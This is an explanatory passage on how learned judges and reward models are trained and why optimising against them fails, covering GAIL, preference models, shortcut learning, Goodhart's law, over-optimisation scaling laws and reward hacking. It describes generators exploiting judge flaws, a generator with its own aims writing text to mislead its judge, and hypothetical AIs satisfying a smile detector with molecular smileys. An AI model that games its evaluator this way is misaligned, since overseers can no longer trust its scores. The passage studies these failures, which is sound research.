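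The experts in these tests were programs that Ho and Ermon had already trained on each task's true score, so imitating them was nearly the same as doing the task well. The results provide little evidence about learning from a mediocre expert, though the theory predicts that the learner would be mediocre too.

GAIL produces a learner, but its discriminator has no lasting use as a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it unsuitable for that purpose because it outputs 0.5 everywhere at the optimum. They wanted a reward that a developer could reuse when the robot or its surroundings changed. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and their method, AIRL, builds the discriminator in a special form:

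D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes that action. The software already has this probability and puts it into the formula, so the network has to learn only f. When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere, as before, but f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action, so f still ranks the actions.

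However, f ranks actions by how often the expert takes them. If we treat each summary in the earlier example as one action, f would be −0.36 for plain, −1.39 for good and −3.00 for excellent. This ranking measures merit only if the expert chooses better actions more often, as Fu and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable for a program trained to near-perfection at a control task, but wrong for an editor who wants to write excellent summaries every time and manages it one time in twenty.

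Even with an ideal expert, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, γ discounts later rewards and Φ is any function of the situation. The added term raises the reward for entering a situation where Φ is high and lowers it for leaving. A learned reward that includes a term suited to one maze may steer the learner into a wall in another. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward that depends only on the situation and a separate part that can absorb the added term. They proved that this recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the situation and actions have predictable effects.

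They then tested whether the reward would transfer. In one task they moved the opening in a maze from the left to the right, and only AIRL with the restricted reward reached the goal consistently. In another they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new learner trained on the AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its back legs, scoring 130.3. The policy copied over from GAIL scored −58.8, and a learner trained on the true reward scored 315.5. But the restriction can lower the score when nothing changes. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 without the restriction and 891.9 with it.

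### Judges trained on choices

A preference model's labels do compare one output with another. The usual way to turn them into scores is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip. It is called the Bradley–Terry formula and has a shorter form,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the judge's score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding ten points to every score would change none of the predictions.

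Suppose readers prefer a good summary to a plain one 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and an excellent one to a good one 80% of the time (4 to 1). The gaps between the scores are the logarithms of these odds, 1.10 and 1.39. If plain summaries score 0, good ones score 1.10 and excellent ones 2.48. The formula then predicts that readers will prefer excellent to plain at odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. The scores don't estimate how often the generator writes excellent summaries, so they stay the same whether it does so 1% of the time or 20%. That frequency only affects how many comparisons of each kind the judge learns from.

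A preference model can also give its highest score to something better than anything in its data. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) tested this with recordings of attempts at a task, ranked from worst to best. The model learned which features went with a higher rank, and its scores predicted performance even for attempts that were much better than any it had seen. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, so it reproduces a poor demonstrator's faults.

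*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gives another reason to use rankings. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any set of unranked demonstrations, since every behaviour is then equally good, but a strict ranking rules it out. The paper also shows that a small enough error in the learned reward is sufficient for surpassing the demonstrator. Labels can't confirm that the error stays small beyond the best labeled example. Suppose readers preferred two facts in a summary to one, and three to two. A judge that has learned to count facts will rightly score a summary with four facts above all of these. It may score one with forty facts even higher, though no label shows whether readers would prefer it.

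### The labels decide

Training a judge with the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't guarantee that it measures preference. Developers sometimes pair a reference output with a generated one and label the reference as preferred without asking anyone. Wiliński and colleagues show that the ideal score then ranks outputs by log p(x) − log q(x), the same order that a discriminator gives. In the earlier example, this difference would be −0.13, 0.27 and 1.61 for the three grades against the early generator, and 0.34, −0.18 and −1.39 against the later one. The developer may call the result a preference model, but its labels record only where each output came from.

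It also works the other way round, because a discriminator's formula with different labels measures something else. *DiVeR* (2026) describes a judge that helps a robot-control model choose between possible actions. Its training data consists of successful and failed attempts, in equal numbers, and its ideal score is

s(x) / [s(x) + f(x)],

where s(x) and f(x) are the frequencies of x in successful and failed attempts. (The method gives extra weight to critical decisions, so the paper treats the final score as a ranking and not as an exact ratio.) This is a success classifier, like the one for the robot with the pencil case. If the robot tries an action ten times as often and it works as reliably as before, s(x) and f(x) grow in proportion and the action keeps its place in the ranking. But somebody or something has to decide what counts as success, and a narrow success gets the same label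 as a brilliant one.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the labels for a similar reason. Labeling all expert text as positive and all generated text as negative encourages a judge to learn style instead of sound reasoning. The method counts generated reasoning as positive when its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative examples include expert reasoning with errors inserted, so the judge can no longer infer the label from style alone.

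The last kind of judge needs no labels for the task. A developer gives an existing language model a list of criteria, called a rubric, and asks it to score an output or pick the better of two. The model applies the rubric using whatever it learned about good writing or correct code in its earlier training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a retrained discriminator instead, and object that good rubrics are hard to write and often need an expert. A rubric is also a written objective, so a developer who uses one has partly returned to defining quality in writing.

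Prompted judges can be inconsistent too. Wiliński and colleagues used one to compare the selected answers with the random ones, and showed it every pair in both orders. Its verdict changed with the order in 142 of 800 comparisons. They counted those as ties, so the 58.2% reported above is a share of the other 658.

| Kind of judge | What each label says | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | This output is a reference, or the generator made it | The output is more common among the references than in the generator's work |
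| Preference model | Someone preferred this output to that one | People would probably choose the output over others |
| Success classifier | This attempt succeeded, or it failed | The output resembles successful attempts more than failed ones |
| Prompted language-model judge | No labels for the task; a rubric states the criteria | The output fits the rubric as the model interprets it |

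## Which standard the examples teach

Labels limit which standards a judge can learn, but standards other than the intended one always fit the same labels. Premise 3 is that the judge will nonetheless learn the intended standard. In a small enough case, we can count these other standards.

Suppose that summaries of the bridge story differ only in whether they are short, whether they name the bridge and whether they give the right month. That makes eight kinds of summary, and 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them into good and bad. Each time an editor labels a new kind, the number of sortings that agree with her labels halves. After she has labeled five kinds, eight sortings remain, one for each possible combination of labels on the other three kinds.

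Real outputs differ in far more than three ways. In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky did the same calculation for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such pictures, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Developers can label only a tiny fraction of the pictures, so the choice among the sortings that fit those labels depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some patterns sooner than others. The bias comes from the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the network learned before. Premise 3 in effect assumes that this bias favours the patterns people had in mind.

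### Tanks or clouds

The best-known story about a network learning the wrong standard from its examples is probably a legend. In Yudkowsky's version, US Army researchers collected 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 photos of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each group, and it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days and the photos of trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had seen several versions of the story, some told as fact, but had never found an original source.

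The story has no source, so it can't show how often real networks fail like this, but its logic holds. The researchers held back half their photos for testing, as careful developers do, but the test could not expose the fault because those photos had the same weather as the rest. Agreement with held-back labels is therefore weaker support for premise 3 than it looks. It rules out a network that has only memorised its training photos, but not one that relies on a coincidence found throughout the collection.

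### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky told the tank story in a dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed that developers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour. In current terms, the recogniser is a frozen judge and the more intelligent machine trains against it.

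In a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if it became powerful enough, would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recogniser would be more accurate than a person and would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

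Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply also titled *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that the machine could tell them apart. He pointed out that a program can tell two pictures apart just by checking whether their pixels differ, but that this doesn't mean it will class them as the user would. Nothing in a photo of a tank marks it as a good example, because it is a good example only of a particular concept. A developer who wanted a weather detector could have supplied the same photos with the same labels and found that the network had learned to spot tanks.

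Yudkowsky imagined a machine trained on three human smiles as positive examples and on dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. The machine later encounters new human smiles and some molecular smiley faces. One standard counts only the human smiles as positive and another also counts the smileys, and both fit the training data exactly. A machine that uses the second standard can tell a smiley from a human face but still puts them in the same class, much as a person might say that both the Mona Lisa and her visitors are smiling.

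Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of contradiction succeeds, because a machine's power and fine perception don't determine which standard it has learned. He also claimed that a planet-sized neural network would have failed in the same way on the same tank photos, which is too strong. A bigger network, or one that had already seen many other pictures, might learn to recognize tanks more readily than weather, though size alone doesn't guarantee this.

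Hibbard could reply that developers should include smileys among the negative examples. This would probably work for smileys, but somebody has to think of each such case in advance, and some cases don't yet exist when the labelers do their work. Yudkowsky's example in *Magical Categories* is Terri Schiavo, an American woman on life support whose case became a public controversy. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody then was on life support and the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled the pictures. In this case the problem starts at premise 2, because the examples don't contain the standard.

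By the time of the exchange, Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he suggested that the machine should keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. He told Yudkowsky that he now rejected hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two proposals. He said the new machine might fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" and count them as agreement. He argued only that the examples would not rule this out, not that it would happen.

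Yudkowsky also described a failure in which premise 3 holds. Even if the recogniser learned exactly what Hibbard meant by a smile, a powerful enough machine could wire people's faces into a permanent smile. The recogniser would identify every smile correctly, and the fault would lie with whoever chose smiles as a measure of happiness.

### What later networks learned

Both men were arguing from imagined cases, and neural networks have since learned a great deal from examples. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that it is naive to expect a network to absorb a concept from labeled cases, and compared this to making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. That comparison now reads badly, because DeepMind's AlphaZero later became stronger than any human player by combining a search through possible moves with a network trained on games it played against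 itself. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who won, so AlphaZero had a correct label for every new game it played, and nobody has such rules for happiness or good summaries.

Concepts without written rules are a better test. In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that deep learning had learned concepts such as human faces. Some commenters on her post argued that networks learn fuzzy human categories far better than anyone could have known in 2008. Others replied that a network may sort ordinary faces correctly and still give its highest score to something very odd, which is an objection to premise 4. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position in between. It notes that image models misclassify some pictures that would not fool a person, yet may be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures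 unlike their training data. But it also says that depending on strange motives in machines more intelligent than people is extremely dangerous.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had expected two separate difficulties: writing down a function that says how good any outcome is, and getting an AI to pursue what the function describes. He thought GPT-4 had made the first look much easier, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good or bad, and he judged its answers to be nearly as reliable as an average person's. Since people can inspect the answers, he thought a later model of this kind could serve as an adequate "human value function".

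A year after making his argument, Barnett regretted his wording and restated one of his main points more simply. He said that many people who worried about AI around 2015 had imagined a system that pursued a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, whereas current language models usually do what their users meant. He had not claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

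The main reply is that an AI can know a standard without being governed by it. Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, whose impression was that past writers expected an AI to work out what people value by reading about them, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". One reason to expect a gap between what an AI knows and what it aims for is that an AI with false beliefs about people will make bad predictions and can learn from them, while an AI with the wrong aims may predict everything correctly and get no such correction.

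Barnett accepts the distinction, so the rejoinder limits what follows from his claim about a function that people can consult, but doesn't refute the claim itself. His evidence was also informal. It was mostly GPT-4's sensible answers to ethical questions, and those questions probably resemble ones already discussed in its training text. The answers support premise 3 on familiar cases, but the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky was about unfamiliar ones.

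A judge built from a language model may already represent many things about a text, including its length, its tone and perhaps whether its reasoning holds up. Training on labels determines which of these affect the score. If length predicts the labels well, the score may depend on length, even if the model can also judge the reasoning.

### A robot judge that memorised the furniture

Researchers have observed this in learned judges. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method of rewarding a robot for looking like an expert. A person controlled a simulated arm to give 100 demonstrations of lifting a red cube, and the discriminator learned to distinguish camera images of the demonstrations from images of the robot's own attempts. Each attempt could earn up to 200 points on the task's true score, but the robot never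 received that score in training.

An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 points with only the red cube on the table, but about 30 when the researchers added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had achieved perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It could recognise a demonstration from those positions alone, whatever the arm did, so its score did little to reward the robot for lifting.

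Two checks support this explanation. When the robot's training attempts started from the same block positions as the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell attempts from demonstrations, and the robot did much better. The researchers also recorded 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored the old demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it misclassified the new ones as the robot's attempts.

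Żołna and colleagues explain why the problem gets worse as training succeeds. At first the discriminator can use relevant differences, because a beginner moves very differently from an expert. These differences shrink as the robot improves, but an irrelevant one, such as the position of a green block, remains just as useful, so the discriminator relies on it more. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same fault and warns that training can end in behaviour that is meaningless for the task.

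The remedy uses the first ten images of each attempt, from both the person and the robot. Hardly anything has happened by then, so any difference between the two groups must be irrelevant. Training now penalises the discriminator for telling these early images apart, which makes it unlearn the features it was using. With this change the robot scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. It also needed random distortion of the images during training, without which it scored only about 10.

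More demonstrations would probably have made the block positions harder to memorise, but they would not have helped in another test, where the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the one the robot used. That difference would appear in every image, however many the researchers collected. The early images again allowed the robot to learn the task, because they showed the colour difference before any lifting had begun. The researchers did not have to list the irrelevant features, but they did have to add a small specification that the demonstrations did not supply, namely which part of the recordings would show only irrelevant features.

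### Style in place of reasoning

With text, a judge has even more ways to recognise who produced an example. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Claudio Fanconi and colleagues therefore label generated solutions by whether their final answers match the expert's, and add damaged copies of expert solutions to the negative examples. For arithmetic problems, they do this by changing numbers, flipping plus and minus signs or swapping the final answer with an earlier figure.

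They measured the effect with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. With labels based only on the source, the trained generator solved 31% of the problems on the first attempt. Once the labels took account of the final answer, it solved 56%. Adding the damaged copies barely changed that figure, which stayed between 56% and 58%, but improved the judge. The correlation between the judge's score and the correctness of a solution was 0.18 with source labels, 0.47 with answer labels, and 0.54 with answer labels plus damaged copies. The score's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

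The better judge was also more useful for selecting solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring solution in a group beat a random choice by 4 percentage points with source labels, 8 with answer labels, and up to 18 with damaged copies. A generator trained for a fixed number of rounds evidently didn't benefit from all of the judge's improvement.

This is good evidence that relabeling can move a judge from one standard towards another while the task stays the same. But the remedy depends on having a short final answer to compare. Two good summaries of the bridge story may have no sentence in common, and a short story has no final answer. Even in arithmetic the labels are imperfect, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues accept this and call the labels intentionally weak.

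### Length and quality

Preference models don't learn from source labels, so they can't take quite the same shortcut, but they can still learn any feature that correlates with people's choices. Length is the best-studied example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models also use lists, jargon and flattery as stand-ins for quality.

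Chosen and rejected answers may differ only slightly in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone could not separate the two groups. People also sometimes choose a longer answer because the extra words contain something they wanted to know. A judge that favours length is then partly right, and ordinary test pairs won't show whether it is responding to the information or to the word count.

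To find out, researchers need pairs in which the longer answer isn't better, just as the Army story needed a photo of a tank on a sunny day. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes such pairs from mathematics questions, because padding a correct answer doesn't make it wrong. A language model padded correct answers to an average of 477 words. An older judge built on the language model DeBERTa scored the padded versions higher, while some state-of-the-art judges made the opposite mistake and marked correct answers down for being long. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead collects real pairs in which the longer or more heavily formatted answer lost, using a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers.

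Developers can't solve the problem just by removing length from the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports earlier results for two methods, one that balanced lengths in the training data and one that separated length from quality inside the judge. Both weakened the link between length and score, but the judges agreed with people less often overall and failed more than twice as often as before on questions where people wanted the longer answer. So length was part of the standard for some questions and irrelevant to others, and the choices alone had not taught the judges to distinguish the two kinds.

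### What more data cannot settle

In these cases, better examples could expose the shortcut. Sometimes, though, even unlimited, correctly labelled examples of the available kind won't help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this problem, which economists and statisticians call partial identifiability, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

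They treat a source of data as a function f. Given a reward R, f(R) is everything the source could ever reveal about it, such as the complete set of choices made by people who judge by R. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of data from that source can show which of the two rewards is right. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the reward. If g(R) is the thing the developer wants to work out, for instance the best behaviour according to R, then the ambiguity is harmless as long as

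f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2).

Harmless cases are common. For example, adding the same number of points to all of a preference model's scores doesn't change which summary ranks first. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a developer who needs only the best behaviour can use any reward with the same best behaviour as the true reward.

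But the same shift can reverse what a robot should do in a task that ends when it succeeds. Suppose a robot has to leave a room, and the true reward is −1 for every second it stays, with a further −1 whenever it bumps into a wall. If people compare clips of twenty seconds each, adding 2 to the reward for every second raises both totals by 40, so their choices stay the same however many clips they compare. Under the true reward, the robot should leave as fast as it safely can. Under the altered one, it gains a point for every second without a bump, so it should stay in the room and avoid the walls for as long as possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen in tasks that end at success or failure.

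The paper also shows that perfectly consistent labelers can reveal too little. Suppose they always prefer an excellent summary to a good one and a good one to a plain one. Their choices fit scores of 0, 1 and 3 for plain, good and excellent summaries, but they also fit scores of 0, 2 and 3. A generator can either write a good summary every time or take a riskier approach that produces an excellent one half the time and a plain one the other half. The risky approach averages 1.5 under both sets of scores, while the safe one scores 1 under the first and 2 under the second, so the labelers' choices don't determine which approach is better. Labelers who sometimes disagree give more information, because the odds of each choice indicate how far apart the grades are, provided the Bradley–Terry formula describes those odds correctly.

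Adding a different kind of data can resolve ambiguity that would remain with more of the same kind. If people compared whole attempts and preferred a ten-second exit to a minute of careful wandering, their preference would rule out the altered reward for the robot, which gives the exit 10 points and the wandering 60. Skalse and colleagues use the same framework to explain that combining demonstrations with choices, or combining behaviour from several tasks, can reduce the ambiguity because each source excludes some rewards that the other allows. Their results describe the most that a learner could recover from unlimited data. A judge trained on a few thousand comparisons is subject to the shortcuts as well as this ambiguity.

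## Why optimising against a fixed judge goes wrong

Better labels can bring a judge's scores closer to the standard people apply, but some error always remains. Premise 4 is that the scores still track quality when an AI is optimised against them. Held-back labels test the judge only on ordinary outputs, whereas optimisation selects outputs with unusually high scores. An output can score high because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

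In the simplest case, the judge is frozen while the generator is trained against it. At first, raising the score usually raises true quality too, though perhaps not by as much. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further increases in the score lower true quality.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

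| Form | What breaks the link between score and quality | Example with a learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect score also selects for its noise | The top-scoring summary out of a hundred is partly good and partly lucky |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual outputs for which the old relationship no longer holds | The judge that learned to count facts gives its top score to a summary with forty of them |
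| Causal | The developer's own intervention breaks the link, for instance by changing something that accompanied quality but did not produce it | Informative summaries tend to be long, so the judge rewards length and the generator adds padding |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals breaks the link | A generator with an aim of its own writes text designed to mislead the judge |

The forms often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to deal with, since someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. Its example is a basketball coach who picks players by height alone and gets a decent team, but not the best one. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the system behaves well up to some point and then changes sharply, often with little warning.

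### The best of 10, 100 and 1,000

For example, suppose an output's true quality and the judge's error about it are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is their sum. But one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 10 although its true quality is −5. A developer generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

1. Leave the flaw aside for now. The score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 lies 2.51 above it, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 1.41 gives average top scores of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58.
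2. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error. The selected outputs therefore have an average quality of 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29.
3. The chance that at least one of the n outputs has the flaw is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which comes to 1.0%, 9.5% and 63.2%. A flawed output practically always wins, because an ordinary one would have to be seven standard deviations above the mean to score 10.
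4. The averages combine the two cases. For n = 1,000, the average score is 0.368 × 4.58 + 0.632 × 10 = 8.0, and the average quality is 0.368 × 2.29 + 0.632 × (−5) = −2.3.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance of a flawed winner | Average score | Average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.0 | −2.3 | 2.3 |

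Quality peaks at about 1.3 when n is around 40. By n = 1,000 it is lower than the average for outputs picked at random, which is about zero, even though the score has risen at every step. The last column shows that noise alone doesn't cause the decline. Without the flaw, half of the apparent gain is luck, but more selection always improves quality.

An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss this flaw. The judge picks the better of two ordinary outputs 75% of the time, and the flaw appears in about one pair in 500, so it changes the judge's overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

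### Measured curves

A real judge may have many flaws, and nobody knows in advance how common they are or how much exploiting them raises the score. Researchers who want to see how optimisation affects true quality have to optimise against a judge and measure true quality along the way. Asking people at every step would take a very large number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used another model in place of people.

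Their gold judge was a preference model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model against each small judge, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and used the gold judge only to measure the results.

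They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. With a gold score of 0 at the start, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality rises at first and β sets how strongly it bends back down. In the first formula, best-of-n selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gains at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the second, reinforcement learning loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

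For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 for n = 10, 100 and 1,000. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they already had.

With a bigger judge, optimisation could go further before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for judges of every size, but β fell smoothly as the judge grew. More labels also helped, though judges of all sizes did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A bigger generator did not exploit the judge sooner, though one might have expected it to. The generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion,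 but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to Goodhart's law. Noise like that in the worked example makes the gold score rise more slowly than the judge's score, which affects α, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore β, mainly to the extremal form of the law, in which the generator produces outputs unlike those the judge was trained on.

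Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which learn from people's choices without training a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts were the measure of quality.

The gold judge made the experiment affordable but limits the conclusions. The labels matched the gold judge's scores perfectly, so the curves show only the damage caused by the gap between a judge and its labels. In practice, labels can also differ from what people want, as Wen and colleagues found when evaluators approved wrong answers. The gold judge and the small judges were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared some blind spots, and an output that both kinds of judge overrated would have counted as good. For both reasons, the curves for human judgement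 could turn down earlier than the measured ones. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak for the adversarial form, and they advise caution in extrapolating to stronger models.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and let K be the KL budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The greatest attainable gain in quality then grows roughly in proportion to

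√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. A larger KL budget therefore doesn't help without more comparisons, and a generator that has to stay close to its starting point can't benefit from more of them.

The proof assumes, for simplicity, that the quality of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It also assumes that each prompt makes a random fraction p of the outputs relevant.

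The KL budget gives one bound on the gain. Shifting a normal distribution upwards by t standard deviations produces a KL divergence of t²/2, the smallest divergence that can raise its mean by that much. A budget of K therefore limits the gain to σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation. Picking the best of 1,000 ordinary outputs comes close to this bound. Its KL divergence is 5.9, which allows a gain of at most 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 3.2.

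The comparisons give the other bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and, because the qualities are independent, provide no information about any others. At most, a developer can hope to find the best relevant output among those 2M. The highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of the limit. One way is to rank about √(2M) outputs by comparing every pair, then choose the highest-ranked relevant ones as far as the KL budget allows. The same limit holds if labelers make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though reaching it may take more comparisons.

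The gold judge in the experiments was a preference model with 70 billion parameters, and the judges trained on its labels had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The gold judge labelled 300 pairs of outputs for each of 1,000 prompts from a public dataset. Aouad and colleagues trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, used each judge to select among up to 8,192 outputs for new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any setting.

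With error-free labels, a formula based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest judge, formulas based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%, so quality clearly grows much more slowly than the number of labels. The evidence for the exact shape is weaker. Each fit used only ten judges, and log M fitted almost as well as √log M for the smallest judge (99.0% against 99.2%), though √log M fitted better for the larger ones. When Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%. They tested best-of-n selection and a method that reweights a fixed pool of outputs, but did not train a generator by reinforcement learning.

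If the law holds, improving through labels alone soon takes a very large number of them. Doubling the gain requires making log M four times as large, which means raising M to the fourth power. Leaving p aside, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

More labels allow more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would add about 2.3 to it. In best-of-n selection, this increase lets the developer choose among roughly ten times as many outputs. It helps less in reinforcement learning, where Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A run at a KL divergence of 10 would use up the extra 2.3 in about 11% more steps.

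The law also covers only how much a developer can gain, not how much harm a flawed judge can do. In the proof, the judge's score equals the expected quality of an output given the comparisons, so going over the budget brings no further gain but does no damage. A trained network has no such guarantee. In the worked example, 500 comparisons would include 1,000 outputs, enough for the flaw to appear about once on average. A flaw that occurs once in a million outputs would take 500,000 comparisons. More data of the same kind therefore tends to reveal common flaws first and miss rare ones, but reinforcement learning can make a rare flaw common once the generator happens to produce it.

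### Why a crude proxy is rarely a safe one

Perhaps a judge needn't be accurate, and can ignore many things people care about, as long as raising its score never makes the output worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a judge an unhackable proxy, meaning that no change to the generator can raise the average proxy score of its output while lowering the output's average true quality.

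There are provably almost no unhackable proxies. If the generator can adjust its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible generators in the same order as true quality does, or if either the proxy or true quality gives every generator the same score. Any useful proxy that is simpler than true quality is therefore hackable.

The condition is so strong because it applies to averages over everything a generator might write. In the earlier example, two sets of scores for plain, good and excellent summaries both fitted the labelers' choices. Suppose the true qualities are 0, 1 and 3, and the judge has learned 0, 2 and 3. The judge ranks every pair of summaries correctly, but training that replaces an even mix of plain and excellent summaries with good ones raises the average score from 1.5 to 2 and lowers the average quality from 1.5 to 1.

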